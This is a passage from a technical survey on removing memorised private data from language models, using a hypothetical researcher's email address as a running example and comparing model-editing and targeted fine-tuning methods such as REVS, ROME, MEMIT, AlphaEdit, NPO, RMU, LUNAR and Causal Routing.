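
For each target token, REVS then works through the model as follows:

1. It runs the model on the prompt, multiplies each feed-forward layer's output by U, and finds the rank of "arga" in the resulting scores. Rank 1 is the most likely token. REVS edits only the layers where "arga" ranks near the top.
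2. Within such a layer, it takes the most active neurons (1,000 of them in Llama-3-8B) and selects the one that promotes "arga" most strongly.
3. It projects this neuron into the vocabulary, v = Un.
4. It replaces the score of "arga" in v with a low number, at first −10.
5. It maps the changed scores back to a neuron, n* = U†v, where U† is the pseudo-inverse of U.
6. It checks the rank of "arga" in the new neuron and adjusts the score until the rank is low enough. It then moves to the next neuron, and stops when the layer as a whole no longer favours "arga" or when it reaches a limit on the number of neurons.

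Step 5 is inexact. Llama-3-8B has 128,256 tokens, but its vectors have only 4,096 entries, so most lists of scores do not correspond to any possible neuron. The pseudo-inverse returns the neuron whose scores come closest, measured by total squared error. If the edit changes the target's score from v_t to l_t, the neuron changes by

n* − n = (l_t − v_t) · U†e_t

where e_t is a list with 1 in the target's place and 0 everywhere else. The neuron therefore moves along a single direction that depends only on the token. However, the 128,255 scores that should stay the same hold it back. Averaged over the vocabulary, only 4,096/128,256 of the requested change survives, or about 3%. This is why REVS has to repeat the step, multiplying the target score by 1.3 when the token still ranks too high and by 0.8 when it has fallen too far.

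To remove email addresses from Llama-3-8B, REVS lowered each target token to about rank 105,000 in each edited neuron and about rank 750 in each layer's output. It edited at most 45 neurons per layer for each token.

### What REVS achieved

The REVS paper looked for secrets that models had memorised in ordinary training. It searched 15,000 passages from the Pile, a public training dataset, all of which an earlier model had memorised. Software flagged 1,631 email addresses in these passages. Given the preceding text, Llama-3-8B reproduced 205 of the addresses exactly, and GPT-J reproduced 288. Llama-3-8B also reproduced 203 long web addresses, but none of the 357 phone numbers. For a third dataset, both models were fine-tuned on invented US social security numbers.

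REVS was compared with six other methods: three that edit the model, including a version of MEMIT that lowers the probability of a token instead of raising it, and three that train the weights. In each run on the natural data, every method had to remove 50 addresses, and the remaining memorised addresses served as the retain set.

Efficacy is the rank of the less likely of the two target tokens in the model's predictions, capped at 100. Specificity is the percentage of retained addresses that the model still reproduces exactly. The overall score is the harmonic mean of efficacy and specificity, so it is low if either is low. The table shows selected results for email addresses in Llama-3-8B.

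| Method | Efficacy | Specificity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVS | 59.7 | 65.7 | 62.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 53.0 | 49.3 | 50.3 |
| MEMIT, modified | 63.6 | 24.8 | 35.4 |
| Max-Entropy (editing) | 69.8 | 20.2 | 31.1 |

REVS did best overall, but the model lost about a third of the email addresses it was supposed to keep. For web addresses, it lost more than two thirds of those it was supposed to keep, and REVS had an overall score of 44.3. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed in either case. REVS scored much higher on social security numbers, at 89.6 overall, but accuracy on arithmetic word problems fell from 47.8% to 44.2%. The developers suggest that accuracy fell because the targets were numbers.

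In GPT-J, REVS scored 80.7 on email addresses, slightly ahead of an editing method called Head-Projection at 78.8. Zeroing neurons scored at most 14.3, and zeroing five neurons erased every address the model was meant to keep.

*REVS* also reports attacks that look for the target tokens inside the model, for instance by multiplying the vector after each layer by U. On a scale where 100 means no attack found the secret, REVS scored 72.0 for email addresses in Llama-3-8B, about the same as Max-Entropy (72.8). For web addresses, REVS scored 82.8 and the next best method scored 56.7.

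After the edit, the models usually completed an address with a plausible substitute or a placeholder. That may not be enough to protect Varga, because her address is her name at a known domain. REVS leaves the domain in place, so a person could guess the rest.

### Causal tracing

Methods for editing facts locate information in a different way. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, which runs the same prompt three times. In the first run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record all its internal vectors. In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which usually spoils the prediction. The third run has the same noise, but the researchers put back one recorded vector at one layer and one position in the text.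 The effect of that vector is

P(Seattle | noise, vector restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

A large effect means that the vector carries information the model needs to recall the fact.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise reduced the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that position recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject as the model finishes reading the subject's name, and that attention later copies those facts to the end of the sentence. In Varga's case, the model would start to retrieve her address at the last token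 of "Varga", before it reaches the word "at".

Causal tracing shows where information passes through the model, but not necessarily which weights hold it. Meng and colleagues therefore tested their conclusion by editing the weights.

### ROME and MEMIT

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) changes W, the second matrix of one feed-forward layer. ROME defines "key" and "value" differently from Geva and colleagues. A key, k, is the full list of neuron activations that a subject produces in the layer, and its value is the layer's whole output, v = Wk. A fact consists of a subject (Ilse Varga), a relation (email address) and an object (ilse.varga@example.org).

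ROME finds the subject's key, k*, by averaging the activations at the last token of the name over 50 short random openings. It then searches by gradient descent for an output, v*, that makes the model give a new answer. The weights stay fixed during this search. Finally, it calculates the new matrix with a formula:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*, so the layer produces the new output for this subject. The matrix C = KKᵀ summarises the keys, K, that ordinary text produces, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia. The inverse of C makes the edit smaller along directions that are common in those keys, which limits the effect on other facts.

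CounterFact, a dataset built to test ROME, contains 21,919 false statements, each paired with the truth. An edit succeeds if the model then gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one. With one edit at a time in GPT-J, ROME succeeded for 99.9% of statements and 99.1% of rephrased prompts. On questions about similar subjects, which the edit should not affect, the model gave the true answer the higher probability 78.9% of the time, compared with 83.0% before editing.

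ROME handles one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT. The columns of K₁ are the keys of the facts to change, V₁ holds the new outputs, and R = V₁ − WK₁ is the gap between the new outputs and the current ones. MEMIT adds to W the change

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (KKᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

This is the least-squares compromise between installing the new facts and keeping the old outputs. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) distinguishes ROME, which requires the new output exactly, from MEMIT, which only minimises the error. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J) so that no single matrix has to change much.

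ROME began to deteriorate at 32 edits. After 10,000 edits, its success rate in GPT-J was 50.2%, no better than choosing randomly between the true and false answers. MEMIT still succeeded for 98.9% of statements and 88.6% of rephrased prompts, but accuracy on similar subjects fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. MEMIT's 10,000 edits took about seven and a half hours.

An unlearning request supplies no new answer for either method to install, so one solution is to teach the model that the text ends where the secret would begin. *KUDA* (2026) argues that editing also transfers poorly to unlearning because the information to remove is often broader and more entangled than a single fact, and because it may come in paragraphs without a subject, relation and object. *REVS* met this second problem when adapting MEMIT for comparison. Many of the memorised emails followed text that named no one, so the adaptation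 used the last characters of the prompt as the subject.

### AlphaEdit's safeguard

MEMIT balances error on old facts against error on new ones, so a large enough set of edits can outweigh the old facts. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) instead restricts the edit to directions orthogonal to the retained keys.

Let K again hold the retained keys, one per column, and let Δ be any change to W. AlphaEdit multiplies Δ by a matrix P for which PK = 0. The output for the retained keys is then

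(W + ΔP)K = WK + Δ(PK) = WK

so it does not change, however large Δ is.

To build P, AlphaEdit computes the eigenvectors of KKᵀ. These are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue of each shows how much the retained keys extend along it. If q is an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero, then

0 = qᵀKKᵀq = ‖Kᵀq‖²

A vector's squared length is zero only if all its entries are zero, so q is perpendicular to every retained key. The directions with this property form the null space. AlphaEdit uses these eigenvectors as the columns of a matrix Q₀ and sets P = Q₀Q₀ᵀ. Since Q₀ᵀK = 0, PK = 0 as well.

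The edit itself minimises

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖²

The first term installs the new outputs, the second discourages large changes, and the third protects earlier edits, whose keys are in K_p. The solution is another direct formula:

ΔP = R K₁ᵀP (K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix. An operator has to compute P only once and can reuse it for every later edit.

In practice the protection is approximate. No one can list everything a model should keep, so Fang and colleagues estimate K from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. A key in Varga's model has 16,384 entries, and 100,000 varied keys would normally extend at least slightly in every direction, leaving no exact null space. AlphaEdit therefore treats eigenvalues below 0.01 as zero.

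### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a layer has two neurons and one output, with weights W = (1, 3). The output measures support for a remembered answer. Varga's address has the key k₁ = (2, 1), so the output is 1 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 5. The edit should reduce this to 0. A colleague's address, which the model should keep, has the key k₀ = (3, 4) and an output of 15.

The smallest change that removes Varga's address is Δ = (−2, −1), which gives the weights (−1, 2). The output for Varga becomes 0, but the colleague's output falls from 15 to 5, because the two keys point in similar directions.

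The direction perpendicular to (3, 4) is q = (0.8, −0.6), which gives the projection

P = qqᵀ = [0.64, −0.48; −0.48, 0.36]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Multiplying P by (3, 4) gives (1.92 − 1.92, −1.44 + 1.44) = (0, 0), as required. The edit may now move the weights only along q. Varga's key extends by 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1 in this direction, so the weights have to move by −5q = (−4, 3), which makes them (−3, 6). The table also includes a third address, with the key (1, 2), that was missing from the retained sample.

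| Address | Key | Original output | After the unprojected edit | After the projected edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varga | (2, 1) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Colleague in the retained sample | (3, 4) | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| Colleague missing from the sample | (1, 2) | 7 | 3 | 9 |

The projected edit preserves the retained fact exactly but has to change the weights more than twice as much (a length of 5 instead of 2.2). It also changes the output for the address that nobody listed. The example leaves out AlphaEdit's penalty on large changes. That penalty would have stopped the edit halfway, with an output of 2.5 for Varga.

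### AlphaEdit in practice

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, in batches of 100. AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9% of statements and 94.2% of rephrased prompts, while MEMIT succeeded on about 65% of each. Scores on six general language tasks stayed at their original level after 3,000 edits, but accuracy on similar subjects fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. This drop is consistent with the proof, which does not cover facts outside the retained sample, such as the third address in the example.

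*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reports nearly the same success rates on the original three models. AlphaEdit also worked on Qwen2.5 and two small Llama models, but it failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2. Gemma-2 rescales the output of each feed-forward layer before adding it to the running sum, which may break the assumption that a change in the weights has a proportional effect. The edited models also wrote incoherent text, even after Suresh and Hariharan replaced a faulty part of the published code. They could not tell whether the remaining problem came from the code or the edits.

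The AlphaEdit paper tests the method on adding new facts, not on removing existing ones. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, AlphaEdit also works well for unlearning, particularly for knowledge from a model's original training, and is good at producing natural refusals. But a refusal is a new answer, and a later section examines whether such edits also change the weights that hold the old answer.

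### Washing out many facts at once

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Scale Knowledge Washing*, tried to remove facts in bulk without installing any replacement. Their method, LAW, looks for the change Δ that disturbs the outputs for the unwanted keys, K_w, as much as possible, while limiting the disturbance to the keys of ordinary text:

maximise ‖ΔK_w‖² subject to ‖ΔK‖² / ‖K‖² ≤ β

A larger β permits more thorough removal but also more damage. No formula gives Δ directly, so LAW improves it step by step, and the result depends heavily on the starting point. GPT-2 XL still gave 92% of the CounterFact answers it had known when LAW started from a random Δ, and 13% when LAW started from a MEMIT edit that replaced each answer with the end-of-text token. LAW then sets β slightly above the disturbance that the MEMIT edit already caused. Before editing each layer, it also checks which facts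 the model still knows and concentrates on those.

The largest test used 332,036 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-J got 40,182 of them right before editing and 13.9% of those (about 5,600) after editing with LAW, compared with 25.4% after MEMIT alone. Average accuracy on three tests that depend less on factual knowledge fell from 65.6% to 63.2% with LAW and to 64.4% with MEMIT. Most fine-tuning methods removed more facts but left the model close to useless. For example, reversing the training objective removed all the facts but reduced accuracy on one of the three tests, predicting the last word of a passage, to zero.

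LAW therefore improves modestly on MEMIT but somewhat weakens other abilities. If each of the 5,600 surviving facts were somebody's address, that would be a serious privacy failure. Wang and colleagues tested only GPT-2 XL and GPT-J because they could not get MEMIT to work well on Llama 2. They note that text without a clear subject, relation and object would be harder to remove. The washed models tended to output a guess instead of a response such as "I don't know"; one, for example, replaced Norway with Denmark.

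### Edits that depend on the wording

An edit is calculated from particular prompts, and a different question may produce a different key. In the test on social security numbers, each number appeared after five sentences. *REVS* used one sentence for the edit and the other four to check whether the removal generalized. In Llama-3-8B, efficacy was 98.9 for the original sentence and 89.7 for the others. In GPT-J, it dropped from almost 100 to 80.2 with REVS, and from 98.5 to 61.2 with the modified MEMIT.

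Large-scale washing (LAW) also removes facts less completely when prompts are rephrased. On CounterFact, GPT-2 XL still gave 10.9% of its original correct answers after LAW when the prompts had their original wording. With rephrased prompts, its accuracy fell from 46.3% to 12.7%, so it kept more than a quarter of its original accuracy.

Reversed questions are even harder to cover. Meng and colleagues point out that "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits. An edit to the key for Varga's name might stop the model from completing her address, but someone who asked whose address it was could still get her name. A question about "the hydrologist who organised the conference" might also bypass the edit, because it doesn't produce the key for "Ilse Varga". *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reports that rephrased questions can still recover content deleted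 with ROME or MEMIT, and that traces of it remain in the model's internal vectors.

### Interference between edits

Removal requests arrive over months or years, so an operator would have to edit the same model repeatedly. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used MEMIT to edit 2,000 facts in GPT-J, one at a time. Accuracy on neighbouring facts declined continuously with both MEMIT and ROME. Both methods also lost some of their earlier edits, and ROME lost almost three times as many as MEMIT. In unlearning, losing an edit could bring back an erased secret.

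AlphaEdit delays this problem. Suresh and Hariharan tested it with up to 10,000 edits, compared with 3,000 in the original tests. By 5,000, the success rate on CounterFact had fallen to between 48% and 49% in all four models, again no better than chance. After 10,000 edits, Llama 3 8B's MMLU score had fallen from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1, and the model had also become worse at recognizing which requests to refuse. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the edits had used up the available null space. GPT-J does not fit this explanation, since its success rate was back at 97.8% after 10,000 edits, and they could not rule out an error in the evaluation.

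### Facts too similar to separate

If the secret's key in the two-neuron layer were (4, 5) instead of (2, 1), it would be almost parallel to the colleague's key, (3, 4), and would extend by only 0.2 in the direction the edit may use. The layer's output for the secret would be 19. Removing it completely would mean changing the weights from (1, 3) to (−75, 60), which would ruin the output for almost any key outside the retained sample. With AlphaEdit's penalty on large changes, the output would fall only to 18.3, so the secret would remain in the layer.

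Real keys have thousands of dimensions, which leaves more room to separate them. But Varga and her colleagues appear on the same page, in the same kind of sentence, with addresses at the same domain, so their keys may well be close together. REVS has no equivalent safeguard, and the retained addresses it destroyed in Llama-3-8B were similar to the ones it removed. An operator could protect the colleagues' addresses by adding their keys to the retained sample before using AlphaEdit, but each added key reduces the space in which the edit can remove Varga's address.

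## Further training restricted to selected weights

Further training needs only examples, so it can remove text that does not fit an editing formula. The operator trains the model with a loss that rewards forgetting, and can freeze most of the weights so that only selected ones change. Qiu and colleagues point out that how to change the weights and which weights to change are separate choices, so an operator can combine almost any loss with almost any selection of weights.

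### The forget-retain loss

Most methods minimise some version of the weighted sum introduced earlier, which can be written as

E_forget[ℓ_f(y | x; θ)] + λ · E_retain[ℓ(y | x; θ)]

where x is a prompt, y is the text that follows it, θ stands for the model's weights and E is an average over a set of examples. The second loss, ℓ = −log P(y | x), is the one used in ordinary training. Some methods replace it with a KL divergence, much as NeuMuter does. A larger λ protects the retain set more strongly. The methods differ mainly in ℓ_f.

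### Gradient ascent

The simplest choice for ℓ_f is log P(y | x), the training loss with its sign reversed. Minimising ℓ_f raises the training loss, which is why the method is called gradient ascent.

The weakness of gradient ascent is that it has no natural stopping point. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the log probability changes with that token's score at a rate of 1 − p. In ordinary training, this rate shrinks to zero as p approaches 1, so the model settles. Gradient ascent lowers p, so the rate rises towards its maximum, from 0.02 at p = 0.98 to 0.99 at p = 0.01. Training therefore pushes hardest on tokens that the model has already stopped predicting. Since the log probability has no lower limit, the loss can keep falling while the weights drift far from their original values.

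Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, proved for a simple classifier that the gradient stays above a positive constant, so training never converges. A retain term slows the damage but can eventually be outweighed by an unbounded forget term.

Another problem is that most tokens in a forget set aren't secret. The phrase "For questions about the programme, write to", for example, is ordinary English, and lowering its probability harms the model without protecting anyone. Qiu and colleagues describe methods that train only on the key tokens or give them more weight.

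### Bounded alternatives: NPO and SimNPO

Negative preference optimization (NPO) compares the current probability of the unwanted text with its probability in the original model, P₀:

ℓ_NPO = −(2/β) · log σ(−β · log[P(y | x) / P₀(y | x)])

As before, σ turns any number into a probability. With ρ = P/P₀, the loss simplifies to (2/β) · log(1 + ρ^β), which can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by

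2ρ^β / (1 + ρ^β)

This factor is 1 at the start, when ρ = 1, and shrinks as the text becomes less likely. The table shows this with β = 0.1 for Varga's address, which starts with a probability of 0.98.

| Probability relative to the original model | Gradient-ascent loss | NPO loss | NPO gradient factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.02 | 13.9 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁵ | −11.5 | 5.5 | 0.48 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | −23.0 | 1.9 | 0.18 |
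| 10⁻²⁰ | −46.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

If the address has eight tokens, the last row means that each token is only about 300 times less likely on average. A smaller β weakens the brake, and as β approaches zero, the gradient approaches that of gradient ascent.

SimNPO drops the original model and divides by the length of the text, |y|:

ℓ_SimNPO = −(2/β) · log σ(−(β/|y|) · log P(y | x) − γ)

Here γ is a margin, often zero. NPO starts with the same factor for every example, including text to which the model already assigned a low probability. SimNPO uses a larger factor for text to which the model still assigns a high probability. With β = 2 and γ = 0, the factor for a passage whose tokens have an average probability of 0.9 is about 45 times as large as for an equally long passage at 0.1.

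A model can still collapse when the loss is bounded. Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, used each of these losses to remove 10% of the invented authors in TOFU, and utility fell to between 0.00 and 0.21. On Llama 3.1 8B, both NPO and SimNPO scored 0.97 for forgetting and zero for utility. The forgetting score is 1 minus the word overlap with the original answer, so a model that writes nonsense scores high. Prenkaj and colleagues ran the older methods with default settings, and careful tuning might have avoided the worst results. Still, the bound applies only to the forget term, and the model can lose much of its utility before that term levels off.

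### Restricting the update with a mask

A mask limits which weights the training can reach. Prenkaj and colleagues write the general form as

θ_u = θ₀ + w ⊙ Δ

where θ₀ holds the original weights, Δ is the change that the loss asks for, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The mask w has one entry per weight, between 0 and 1. Ordinary fine-tuning sets every entry to 1. If the operator had located 300 neurons behind Varga's address, w would be 1 for their 2.5 million weights and 0 for all the others.

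To see what makes a good mask, take one module of the model, such as a single weight matrix. Let g_f be the gradient of the ordinary loss on the forget set, and g_r the same for the retain set. A small step of gradient ascent moves the module by ηg_f. To a first approximation, the loss on the forget set rises by η‖g_f‖², which is the aim, and the loss on the retain set rises by η(g_f · g_r), which is the damage. The damage per unit of forgetting is therefore

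(‖g_r‖ / ‖g_f‖) · cos φ

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. A module is a good target if the forget set has a much larger gradient there than the retain set, or if the two gradients point in different directions.

### Choosing modules, weights or layers

MemFlex (2024) trains only the modules where the forget gradient is large and points in a different direction from the retain gradient. WAGLE (2024) selects individual weights. It estimates how much each weight contributes to unlearning, taking into account the effect on retained knowledge, and applies a standard loss such as NPO to the most influential ones.

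In a comparison by Wuerkaixi and colleagues, WAGLE at first removed too little to be effective. They tried to make Phi-1.5, a small open model, forget four invented authors, and treated an overlap of about 0.35 with the original answers as sufficient forgetting. WAGLE reduced the overlap only from 0.96 to 0.77, while NPO with a retain term reached 0.38 with almost the same utility.

Whole layers are a coarser unit. Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, introduced FOM-UL, which scores each layer by

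Sig(layer) = ‖g_f‖ / (‖g_r‖ + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. FOM-UL selects layers that score above a threshold, up to a maximum number, and freezes the rest. Within the selected layers it climbs the loss on the forget set and descends the loss on the retain set. A third term, called the mismatch loss, pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from those of the original model. If the model still reproduces too much, FOM-UL adds the next-highest layer and continues. It computes the scores once, before training starts.

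This score ignores the angle between the forget and retain gradients. Suppose a module's forget gradient is (3, 4). Each unit of forgetting does 0.96 units of damage if the retain gradient is (4, 3), but none if it is (4, −3). FOM-UL gives both cases a score of 1.

Ranjan and colleagues report that Llama-3.2-1B's residual memorisation on TOFU fell from 5.80 to 1.24 on a ten-point scale, about level with the 1.28 of LUNAR, a method described below. Knowledge of the retain set stayed at 2.90, while LUNAR reduced it to 2.06. Training with the retain term alone lowered memorisation to 2.28, so the terms meant to cause forgetting account for the smaller part of the drop.

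These numbers may be unreliable. The untouched model has exactly the same four scores on TOFU, news articles, Harry Potter text and a privacy benchmark, which is hard to believe for such different material. The paper also gives 7 million as the number of weights that FOM-UL trained in Llama-2-7B, but a single attention matrix in that model has about 17 million, so either FOM-UL trained less than one full matrix or the count is wrong. The layer score is sensible and takes little compute, but its advantage over LUNAR needs a separate test.

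The best layer may also differ from one forget example to the next. *TULIP* (2026) selects a layer for each input and applies the loss there. Adding this selection to three methods (gradient ascent with a retain term, NPO and SimNPO) raised their utility to around 0.94, nearly matching the oracle in the same comparison. *TULIP* attributes the improvement to leaving the last layers intact, since those layers turn the model's internal vectors into words for every subject.

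### Steering internal vectors at random with RMU

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) acts on the vectors inside the model, unlike the losses described so far, which act on its output. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU to remove hazardous knowledge, and later papers often use it as a baseline.

RMU draws a random vector u of length 1 and keeps it fixed. Let M(t) be the vector that leaves a chosen layer at token t, and M₀(t) the corresponding vector in the original model. The two losses are

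L_forget = average of ‖M(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens of the forget set

L_retain = average of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖² over the tokens of the retain set

and RMU minimises L_forget + α·L_retain. The number c sets the length of the target vector. Hazardous text therefore ends up as a long vector in an arbitrary direction, which the later layers cannot process, while ordinary text keeps its original vectors. Both losses have a minimum of zero, so nothing runs away as in gradient ascent. RMU updates only the chosen layer and the two before it.

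Dang, Pham and colleagues showed mathematically that steering the vectors in this way reduces the model's confidence in the tokens it generates (*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*).

For the test, Li and colleagues and a group of technical consultants wrote 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. They unlearned only biosecurity and cybersecurity, using biology papers and GitHub documents as the forget sets and Wikipedia text as the retain set. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU. Guessing would score 25%.

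| Model | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Although the MMLU score changed little, Zephyr-7B lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which are close to the subjects being removed. It kept its college biology and computer science. The retain loss used Wikipedia text, which contains little about where harmless virology ends, so it gave these neighbouring subjects little protection. Li and colleagues had collected retain sets closer to the two removed subjects, but RMU worked better without them because training on similar text tended to restore the removed knowledge. Varga's operator would have the same difficulty preserving her colleagues' addresses.

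### Redirecting to a refusal with LUNAR

A model treated with RMU may write gibberish when asked about the removed subject. *LUNAR* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) instead moves the vectors to the region where the model responds that it cannot answer.

LUNAR first runs the model on a set of reference prompts that it already declines. These can be harmful requests, or questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of an invented country. It then computes the average feed-forward output in one layer for the reference prompts and for the forget set. The difference is the redirection vector:

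r = average over reference prompts − average over forget set

LUNAR trains the layer so that its feed-forward output for each forget-set token becomes the old output plus r, while its output for each retain-set token stays the same. Training changes only the layer's second feed-forward matrix, the down-projection, which is also the matrix that ROME edits.

The layer has no non-linear function after this matrix, so the problem has a direct solution. If the rows of H are the inputs to the matrix for all the tokens, and the rows of A are the target outputs, then

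Ŵ = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹HᵀA

where λ is a small stabilising constant. Like MEMIT's formula, this is a least-squares compromise between new and old outputs. Inverting such a large matrix is expensive, so Shen and colleagues use gradient descent in practice, but the formula shows that the training has a definite end point.

LUNAR chooses the layer by trying candidates and comparing the model's replies with two groups of sentences. It selects the layer that makes the replies most similar to "I don't have access to this information" and least similar to a refusal on grounds of danger or ethics.

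Shen and colleagues measured success with the deviation score:

DS = 100 · √(F² + (1 − R)²)

F is the word overlap with the original answers on the forget set, ideally 0, and R is the overlap on the retain set, ideally 1. A model with F = 0.05 and R = 0.95 scores about 7. The tests used TOFU and PISTOL. PISTOL is a set of questions about invented contracts, with short answers such as dates.

| Dataset and model | LUNAR | Best other unlearning method | Retrained without the forget set |
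|---|---|---|---|
| PISTOL, Llama2-7B | 7.8 | 22.8 | 34.1 |
| PISTOL, Gemma-7B | 6.3 | 23.4 | 26.1 |
| PISTOL, Qwen2-7B | 5.9 | 24.6 | 33.0 |
| TOFU, Llama2-7B | 14.9 | 15.2 | 31.7 |
| TOFU, Gemma-7B | 13.1 | 20.2 | 32.5 |
| TOFU, Qwen2-7B | 14.3 | 25.2 | 36.1 |

The headline improvement of 2.9 to 11.7 times was measured on PISTOL, and the upper figure compares LUNAR with the weakest method. On TOFU with Llama2-7B, LUNAR performs about as well as a method that trains the model to prefer refusals. Shen and colleagues explain that its refusals repeat words from the question, which raises the overlap with TOFU's longer answers.

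LUNAR also gets a far better deviation score than the retrained model. When asked for the date of a contract it has never seen, the retrained model invents a date, which overlaps with the real one more than a refusal does. The score therefore rewards a clear refusal more than similarity to a retrained model. A refusal is probably better for Varga, since a guess might be right. But a model that declines to answer about her and guesses about everyone else reveals that someone has treated her name specially.

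A version of LUNAR that changed several layers withstood most of the attacks in the paper. On PISTOL with Llama2-7B, the overlap on the forget set was 0.007 before the attacks, 0.019 with rephrased questions, and 0.117 when the researchers skipped the modified layers. Some of the last increase came from chance word matches and lucky guesses. The conference version, *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025), attributes a 20-fold gain in efficiency to training a single matrix.

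### Switching parts of the vector off with Causal Routing

A changed weight affects every prompt, including prompts unrelated to the secret. Prenkaj and colleagues instead freeze the whole model and attach small networks, called routers, that determine at each token whether to intervene.

Causal Routing looks at the vectors that leave the last four blocks. For each forget-set example it averages the vector over all tokens, then ranks the vector's entries by how much these averages vary from one example to the next. The paper calls the entries neurons, though they belong to the running sum and not to a feed-forward layer. The most variable ones become candidates for suppression. In each of the four blocks, a router reads the vector and multiplies each candidate entry by a gate between 0 and 1. Training minimises

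(average gate on the forget set) + λ · (average gate on the retain set − 1)²

so that gates close for the forget set and stay open otherwise. This formula also provides a check. If a router could not tell the two sets apart, it would have to use one gate value w for both, and w + λ(w − 1)² is lowest at w = 1 − 1/(2λ), or 0.5 for λ = 1. In the TOFU test, the gates averaged 0.01 to 0.06 on the forget set and 0.79 to 0.85 on the retain set, so the routers did distinguish them.

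With 10% of TOFU's authors removed, Llama 3.1 8B kept a utility of 0.53, compared with zero with NPO. On LUNAR's own selection of TOFU authors, Causal Routing had a deviation score of 7.1 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 13.2 for LUNAR. Prenkaj and colleagues also removed knowledge of 20 real people from Phi-3-mini, reducing average recall from 0.532 to 0.048. Recall under adversarial prompts was 0.052, compared with 0.250 for the strongest alternative.

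Gating randomly chosen entries left the models close to their original state, so the choice of entries mattered. Gating fewer entries lowered utility in Phi-3-mini. On a smaller TOFU test, it dropped from 0.38 to 0.08 when the method gated the top 1% of entries instead of the top 5%, apparently because the router closed the remaining gates more tightly.

Prenkaj and colleagues go too far in concluding that the knowledge is "gone". Causal Routing, like Neuron Adjust, leaves the original weights unchanged, so it suits only a company that keeps its model on its own servers.

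### Low-rank updates

Another way to limit training is to restrict the form of the change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d_out rows and d_in columns, B has d_out rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d_in columns. One feed-forward matrix in Varga's model has 4,096 × 16,384 weights, or about 67 million. With r = 16, B and A together have about 328,000 weights, less than 0.5% as many. The correction applies to every weight in W₀, but it can change the output in only 16 independent directions.

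Xiao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*, choose those directions by looking at the layer's outputs instead of scoring individual weights. They argue that weight scores are unreliable because one weight usually serves several concepts. Their method, ReGLU, runs some forget and retain examples through the model and records the outputs h = W₀x. It then computes

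C = (1 − β) · E_forget[hhᵀ] − β · E_retain[hhᵀ]

The top r eigenvectors of C are the directions in which forget-set outputs are large and retain-set outputs are small. They form the columns of a matrix Q, which gives the starting values B = Q and A = QᵀW₀. The parameter β sets the balance between the two sets, and a value of 0.3 worked best in the tests.

During training, ReGLU adds the penalty ‖BᵀP‖², where the columns of P are the main directions of the retain-set outputs. This pushes the correction away from those directions. It protects retain-set outputs less than AlphaEdit's projection does, because it only influences the direction in which the output moves, and retain-set text can still trigger a change.

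ReGLU works with different forget losses. The best results on TOFU came with the inverted hinge loss,

1 + P(correct token) − P(most likely other token)

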